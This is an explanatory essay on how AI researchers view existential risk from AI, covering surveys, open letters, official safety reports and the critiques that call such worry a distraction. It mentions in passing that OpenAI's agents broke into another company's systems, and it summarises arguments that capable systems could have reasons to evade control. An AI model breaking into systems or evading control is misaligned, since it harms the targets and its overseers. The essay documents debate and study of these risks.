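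Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that AI or machine learning systems could plausibly make decisions that lead, this century, to a catastrophe as severe as all-out nuclear war or worse.

This figure measures agreement with the statement, not the chance of extinction. One person may call a catastrophe plausible at 1% and another only at 20%. An all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the statement is more about catastrophic risk than existential risk. Respondents could also agree with it without expecting an AI system to pursue its own goals. According to the forum post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, some imagined a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and causes a weapons launch.

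Many respondents complained about the wording. Some said that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the data, the design and the uses. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates the share of researchers who are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is reasonable for serious harm in general, but 36% could easily be too high as an estimate of the share worried about extinction.

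Press coverage mostly left out these details. Fortune (2023), which took the figure from an annual report by Stanford University, wrote that 36% were "warning" that AI decisions could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe". Respondents never saw the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which comes from a short label in the paper, and agreeing weakly with someone else's statement is milder than issuing a warning.

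About 87% of the same respondents expected the future effect of NLP research to be good on balance, and 23% both expected this and agreed with the statement about catastrophe. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed with the catastrophe statement more often than respondents as a whole.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. In the version published at the field's main conference in 2023, the average guess for the catastrophe statement was 37%, almost exactly right. Respondents were not good at guessing in general. They expected 47% to agree that larger versions of existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. So by mid-2022, researchers in this field collectively had an accurate idea of how common the worry was. That counts against the suggestion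 that worried researchers kept quiet because they believed they were almost alone, although they could still have feared the reaction of the other two thirds.

### ESPAI 2022

AI Impacts repeated its survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It randomly selected half of the researchers who published at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, contacted about 4,271 of them and received 738 responses, some of them partial, which it reported as a response rate of 17%. The organisers promised on the first page of the questionnaire, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), to keep individual answers anonymous.

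The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who put the probability at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), a peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. It also reports that 48% of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

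"Extremely bad" could cover disasters well short of extinction, so AI Impacts added two questions about extinction or something equally permanent. One was about AI advances in general, and the other was about a failure to control advanced AI systems. The median estimates were 5% and 10%, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%, although only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second. They answered before ChatGPT's release and the public warnings of 2023, so neither can explain the results.

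### ESPAI 2023

The third ESPAI was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It offered each $50, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those with working email addresses.

Nearly all of them answered the old five-outcome question. The median for "extremely bad" was still 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more. Participants also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is very close to the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. The three questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The counts, medians and means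 come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), and the last column comes from the later version by Grace and colleagues.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
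| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents gave higher probabilities to extinction from a failure to control AI systems than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result shows that wording alone can move these estimates by several percentage points. Critics have also questioned how much the estimates mean.

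Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation and many prominent researchers signed public letters about its dangers. The year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. But answers to the two repeated extinction questions barely changed, and on the question with five outcomes, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If existential risk became easier to discuss in 2023, the reason is probably not a sudden change in what researchers privately believed about it.

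### How the median can be 5% and the mean 16%

The gap between the two averages comes from a minority who gave very high answers. Suppose that nine researchers estimate the probability of extinction as follows:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 65%

The median is the fifth answer, 5%. The nine answers add up to 144, so the mean is 144 ÷ 9 = 16%. Four of the nine, or 44%, gave 10% or more. If the most worried researcher changes her answer from 65% to 20%, the mean drops to 11% and the median stays at 5%.

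The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried respondents are. Nearly half of the respondents gave at least 10%, which readers can't tell from the median alone. The mean alone would suggest that a typical researcher sees about a one-in-six chance of extinction, three times the typical answer. AI Impacts specifically warns against misreading a median of 5% as meaning that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

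### Hope and worry in the same people

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Simple questions about optimism are hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, in which 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. The ESPAI answers suggest that many of the optimistic professors might have given a substantial probability of disaster if asked, so their optimism may not mean that they reject existential risk.

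Respondents were more concerned about some other risks than about extinction. When the 2023 survey presented eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh by degree of concern. The survey also found that 55% thought people's worries about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, though a researcher could evidently hold this view and still think AI might end in disaster.

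About 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had, compared with 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying "long-term existential risks". Half of the respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to their answers. The 70% figure therefore measures support for a wide range of work, most of which someone unconcerned about extinction could endorse.

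The surveys also included a more specific question about the problem Russell describes. In 2023, 54% of respondents gave the problem one of the two highest ratings for importance, up from 39% in 2016, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. As in 2016, respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

Researchers were almost evenly split on how fast AI should progress. When asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate (5% much slower), 27% the current rate, and 38% a faster one (16% much faster). Most researchers agreed that safety deserved more work, but there was no similar agreement on slowing AI down, which an open letter had demanded that spring.

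## How did the worry gain acceptance after 2022?

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Nearly all the sceptics of the 2010s had argued that human-level AI was too far away to worry about yet, and these two systems undermined that argument.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

Andrew Ng had argued in 2015 that human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those behind that era's translation programs. GPT-4, like those programs, was a neural network that had learned mainly from huge amounts of text. Bengio (2025) recalls in *International AI Safety Report* that only a few years earlier the best language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. Now such systems could write computer programs and hold long, open-ended conversations.

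Yann LeCun's 2019 objection that essentially no AI system was autonomous also became harder to maintain. GPT-4 did not act on its own, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that people quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models.

None of this proved that human-level AI was near. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues conceded that current systems lacked important capabilities and that nobody knew how long these would take to develop. But sceptics who wanted to put off safety work had to be confident that there was plenty of time, and that confidence was now hard to justify. ESPAI respondents had brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward to 2047, when someone who began a doctorate in 2023 could expect to be in mid-career.

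ChatGPT did not refute the sceptics' other arguments, because it did not show whether engineers would build adequate safeguards or whether an intelligent machine would seek power.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The first of the year's big public documents was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, about a week after GPT-4's release. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the proposed pause, which the laboratories did not carry out, they and independent experts would have written shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Other AI research could have continued.

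The institute justified the request by asking whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear, and someone who worried only about propaganda had a reason to sign.

More than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives had signed the letter by 31 March, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The count of professors includes every subject. Three of the most prominent signatories were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and former president of AAAI. The NZ Herald noted that few people at the leading AI companies signed. Geoffrey Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign either.

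The total number of signatures is a poor measure of support. The institute's website shows 31,810, but a paper by two MIT students reported over 50,000 within two months. Pranksters also added other people's names before the institute tightened its checks.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, the two students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories what they believed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails produced 37 contributions, and they interviewed 21 signatories. The contributors included retired and active AI researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents.

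Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

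The signatories the students interviewed had signed mainly because they wanted someone to pay attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious in a race that no company could leave on its own without losing out. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Their own worries were mostly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and companies releasing products that nobody understood. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told the students. Only a few interviewees shared the letter's focus on existential risk. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

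The study was a course paper without peer review, and the students acknowledged its very small sample and sampling bias. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and signatories who wanted to qualify their support may have been especially keen to reply. The study therefore cannot establish what share of all signatories feared extinction. It does show that respected academics signed the letter while rejecting much of it, and the institute acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with it. The institute had consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations on the draft, but the other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

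A signature on the pause letter was therefore reliable evidence only that the signer thought AI was moving so fast that its risks needed public discussion. Counting all 1,500 professors who signed as fearing for humanity's survival overstates what they endorsed.

### The AAAI leaders' letter of April 2023

Two weeks after the pause letter, nineteen past, current and incoming presidents of AAAI published another letter to offer "a balanced perspective". Fourteen listed a university affiliation. Only AAAI presidents could sign, so the absence of other well-known researchers is not evidence of their views.

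The presidents began with AI's benefits, such as cancer screening and predicting protein structures. They then listed its dangers as errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, misuse by bad actors and effects on jobs. The list did not include extinction or loss of control. The presidents wanted governments to fund academic research on large models and regulate applications "insightfully", and companies to give university researchers access to their models, but they did not ask for a pause.

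They also asked AAAI and its members to do more work on safety and on AI's short-term and "longer-term effects", and to give these subjects a place at the field's main conferences. The request was modest, but it came from people with influence over those conferences. Selman signed both this letter and the pause letter. Eric Horvitz, who had convened AAAI's discussions of long-term AI in 2008–2009, also signed this one. In the spring of 2023, the leaders of the profession were willing to speak together about managing AI's risks, though still in terms a sceptic could have accepted.

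### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a law, a pause or a budget.

Earlier that month Hinton had left Google so that he could warn about the danger, as *Taking control* (2023), an advocacy paper, recounts. Bengio, who had already signed the pause letter, was now saying that people could lose control of AI systems in "as little as a few years". The two were the most cited computer scientists in the world, and both signed the statement. Machine learning researchers could dismiss the best-known people raising the alarm in 2014 (a philosopher, a physicist and an entrepreneur) as outsiders, but they could not plausibly say that Hinton and Bengio did not understand neural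 networks.

Several hundred AI researchers signed the statement, including Russell, the security researcher Dawn Song, professors at Chinese universities, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. Meyer (2023) noted that many of the leading figures on the list had not signed the pause letter, which had asked companies to stop their most valuable work. The center checked each name by email or personal contact, so its list is more reliable than the pause letter's.

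The center pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent academic sceptic. In July more than 1,370 people, some of them academics, signed an opposing letter to insist that AI was not an existential threat (Fortune, 2023).

Signing this statement was clearer evidence of concern about extinction than signing the pause letter. Because the statement was a single sentence, signatories could not endorse some parts and ignore others, so a sincere signatory had to believe that the risk of extinction was real enough to deserve a worldwide effort. But the statement gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it without expecting any machine to escape control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim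 Report)* (2024) noted that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The full edition of January 2025 was less careful and listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign.

Barto's case shows that the two kinds of worry can coexist. In an interview with Struckman in late April, Barto complained that AI developers ignored ordinary engineering caution, worried about political manipulation, and raised the old problem of a machine that optimises what people ask for instead of what they want. A month later he signed the statement on extinction.

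### The *Science* article of May 2024

Unlike the letters, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* committed its 25 authors to a detailed argument and a programme. They posted it in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. All but one gave a university affiliation, and four worked at universities in China. Alongside computer scientists, the group included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

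Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next". Besides the increase in safety research funding described in the opening section, they wanted governments to have the power to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appeared. Developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do something similar. Outside auditors would have access to a model from the start of its development, and the law would protect employees who reported problems.

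Many of these rules would take effect only when AI reached specified levels of ability. The paper thus addressed disagreement about timing, since a sceptic who expects no dangerous system for a century could still accept a rule that applies only to dangerous systems.

The paper calls itself a "short consensus paper", but the consensus was among people who had agreed to write it, and no leading sceptic took part. Even so, the authors admit that researchers have not agreed on how extreme risks would arise or how to manage them. The paper shows that about two dozen respected people, including two Turing Award winners who had already spoken out, were willing to defend specific policies in a leading journal, but it reveals little about other researchers' views.

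### Loss of control in official science

At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with Bengio as its chair. The interim version, published in May 2024, attributed concern about loss of control to "a subset of researchers" and called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious". Little research had assessed the risk, and the report's writers warned that expert opinion could offer some guidance but not replace that research.

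The first full edition followed in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its definition of loss of control included the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues changed this condition to regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. According to both editions, some experts find it credible that humanity could be pushed to the margins or die out. Both are official documents, and they include this view without endorsing it.

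In the 2025 edition, Bengio described three groups of experts: some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The 2026 summary has only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to merit attention. The 2026 edition also cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four against. Neither edition estimates how many experts belong to each group.

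The 2025 edition also discussed an argument that professors had debated in Facebook comments in 2019. It repeated Russell's remark that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and described mathematical models in which most goals give a capable system a reason to evade control. It then explained that these models prove less than they seem to, partly because some of the main ones falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. Many also rely on the idea that a system has "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose AI. Alex Turner had made a similar complaint about the 2019 debate.

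Well-known critics of the 2023 warnings helped with both editions of the review. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had attacked the pause letter, calling it "misleading" in the title of their piece. Narayanan later served as a senior adviser to the review, and Kapoor joined its writing group. Both editions carry a disclaimer that being named as a contributor does not imply agreement with every chapter.

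However, seven of the *Science* article's 25 authors contributed to the 2025 edition of the review, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, and Bengio had final responsibility for the text, so official acceptance is not fully independent of the people who had raised the alarm. But the review gave a lot of space to the view that loss of control is implausible, which it probably would not have done if they had simply used it to promote their own opinions.

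Other official and expert bodies have since addressed the subject with similar caution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) made assessing the risk of losing control a research priority and noted that experts disagreed about how likely it was. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the United Nations published its own brief, described in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief also declined to predict a severe loss of control.

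### Persuasion, famous names or new capabilities?

GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came within about eleven weeks. Their timing cannot show whether researchers found the arguments convincing, deferred to famous colleagues or reacted to the new systems. The surveys provide slightly better evidence of researchers' reasons.

The evidence that researchers were persuaded by arguments is fairly weak. The main arguments of 2023 were already available in 2019, and the extinction statement contained no argument. Many more researchers must have heard the arguments during 2023, yet the answers to ESPAI's two repeated questions about extinction barely changed between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Researchers may have been persuaded more gradually. More respondents gave high importance to the problem Russell describes in 2023 than in 2016, but AI also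 changed a great deal in those years, which could explain the increase.

Famous signatories affected the public debate. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that he had expected the pause letter to have an impact because of its main signatories. Ng still rejected the worry, but he responded to the extinction statement in *Existential Risk?* and noted that scientists he respected had signed it. Researchers do not seem to have deferred to Hinton and Bengio in private, however, since their estimates of extinction were no higher in October 2023, five months after the statement.

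Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, offered another explanation. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, he described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had shared their concerns only in private. He added that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Hendrycks had organised the statement and had an interest in this account, but the surveys support part of it. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 48% of ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. His claim that people in AI underestimated how many colleagues were worried fits less well with the survey of NLP researchers, who guessed almost exactly how many of their colleagues thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

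The best evidence that researchers were responding to new capabilities is that they moved their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier but left their estimates of extinction risk about the same. Impressive new systems would naturally change forecasts of when AI will match people, but not necessarily views of what happens afterwards. The possibility that the same risk will arrive sooner is also a good reason to speak up now. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* link the renewed concern to progress in AI. In a note to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had achieved a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach, on a test of abstract reasoning.

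Deference to Hinton and Bengio could still have influenced the new dates, because both were saying publicly that AI was advancing faster than expected. They were reacting to the same systems, so a researcher who trusted them would have been responding indirectly to new capabilities. To separate the effect of deference from that of the capabilities themselves, someone would have to show comparable groups of researchers the same warning with and without the famous signatures, then ask each group for its dates and its estimate of the risk.

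## Why do some academics call the worry a distraction?

Many of the academics who objected to the warnings of 2023 argued that the warnings drew attention and money away from people whom AI was already harming. Earlier sceptics, such as Brooks and Etzioni, had instead argued that dangerous AI was too far off to matter.

### The argument in steps

The distraction argument runs as follows:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
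2. Talk of extinction takes up a large share of them.
3. Less is left for people whom AI harms now.
4. AI companies gain, because regulators prepare for a distant threat instead of policing products already on sale.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American in 2023, listed harms they had in mind, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

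Attention and money are limited, but it is a factual question whether talk of extinction uses them up and whether anyone loses as a result. Companies could also profit from such talk without making anyone else worse off.

### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the environmental costs and biases of large language models. The title refers to the view that these models string likely words together without understanding them. Its authors did not welcome the citation. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google before joining the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

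Mitchell and three co-authors then published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They named three harms that the letter had left out: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media damaging the supply of information, and a few people gaining too much power.

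The complaint about omissions was only partly fair, because the letter's first question was whether machines should flood the news with propaganda. Bender said she was glad of that question but called the ones after it "just unhinged AI hype, helping those building this stuff sell it", according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*.

Gebru and her co-authors' second objection was that people who imagine a chatbot as a powerful mind may trust its answers too readily, and may blame the machine for harm when they should blame the company that built it. The four therefore wanted laws that would hold builders responsible for what their products generate and force them to disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants, artists, gig workers and those who filter disturbing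 output from AI systems. They did not want to leave such decisions to academics who had financial ties to Silicon Valley and whose field was booming. In the passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they said that the letter itself did not surprise them, but that the number of computing professionals who had signed it dismayed them.

Other critics also thought the letter would hurt regulation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said it distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. After Hinton began to issue his own warnings that spring, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford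 Internet Institute, objected to science fiction "dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning of present risks for many years.

### The objection in *Nature* and *Science*

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* made this argument in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify two main complaints in it. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to develop AI, which benefits technology companies and makes war with AI weapons more likely. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and regulation. The editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

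Price, a Cambridge philosopher, replied that the editors had neglected a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. He thought *Nature* lacked the expertise to dismiss the concerns of researchers such as Stuart Russell, and he objected to the way it questioned their motives. He answered the usual objection to such a rule, that a terrifying enough story would justify banning almost anything, however improbable, by saying that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

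His rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but a funding agency can't use it to decide how to divide its budget, nor can a newspaper use it to decide how many front pages to give to extinction. Price accepted that time and money are limited, and recommended that the same community work on short-term and long-term risks together.

*Nature*'s objection was about priority, which also depends on urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the extinction statement, asked whether the statement's signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did, it argued, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This argument is effective against executives who sign warnings and carry on building, but less so against academics who want long-term safety research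 to start early.

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science*, made a narrower criticism. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical research agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. They objected to who set the research agenda and how narrowly, but they did not ask anyone to drop future risks, and they wanted their approach to limit both "current and potential dangers".

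Many of the best-known advocates of the distraction argument are not mainstream machine learning academics in the sense used here. Bender is a linguist, Lazar is a philosopher, and Gebru and Mitchell work outside universities. Narayanan is a computer science professor, and so is Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher who criticised the pause letter after it cited her work. Their prominence doesn't show how common the view is among people who publish at the main conferences.

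### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru later went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), where she and the philosopher Torres argued that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, comes from a group of related ideologies. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

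According to Gebru and Torres, these ideologies have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. In their view, the people building AGI share a world view with many of those warning about it, so a debate between them leaves everyone else out.

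Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label explains anything. It covers both people who want superintelligent machines as soon as possible and people who want to prevent anyone from building them, so it is a poor guide to what a given person will support. It is also hard to apply to Hinton and Bengio, who made their careers in neural networks. Even a correct history of an idea does not show that the idea is false, so someone who got her interest in extinction from a disreputable movement could still be right about whether engineers can control a superhuman machine.

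The history matters more to the question of whose interests researchers have in mind when they speak of benefiting humanity. Gebru and Torres's practical advice does not depend on the history either. They urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" instead of an all-purpose system. People who fear losing control of AI could agree for their own reasons, since a system limited to one task is easier to test and less able to take over.

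### Did donors build the field?

Some critics also claim that concern about existential risk has spread because rich people funded it. Elon Musk's foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

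*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed academic study of the subject. Ahmed and her colleagues studied how people concerned about AI's long-term dangers had become an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said they began by looking at the FTX Future Fund to see who did this work.

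They found that the activities reinforced one another. A typical recruit might join a student group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take career advice from the community, and then work on language models at a company while following safety research on the forums. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence the wider discussion of AI. Ahmed said the community had not been very large in 2022 but was very well funded by philanthropies and individual technology billionaires. Its members often posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. She said the community had also helped create grant pools of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American academic research.

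This is good evidence that donors helped the field grow quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so their study cannot show whether money shaped AI safety more than it shaped other parts of AI research. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing the study, saw a similar influence on computer science as a whole. They wrote that what researchers can publish in that field appears "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

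The usual reply to the donor critique is that who funds a researcher does not determine whether her argument is sound. The funding is a reason to check the argument more carefully, and to be wary of treating each paper or organisation as an independent opinion. The same caution applies to critics with industry ties, including Mitchell at Hugging Face.

Donations also cannot easily explain the views of machine learning researchers in general. Conference authors already gave some probability to disaster in the first ESPAI survey, six years before Bankman-Fried's fund made its grants. Musk had paid for some safety research by then, but his money seems unlikely to have changed the private views of hundreds of researchers.

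### Do extinction stories reduce concern about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the distraction argument on members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

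Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

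The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings. The P-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
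| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it, with a rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the range. The reading did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in Study 1 it made them slightly more worried. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Similarly, researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey were more concerned about false information than about a powerful AI system with the wrong goals.

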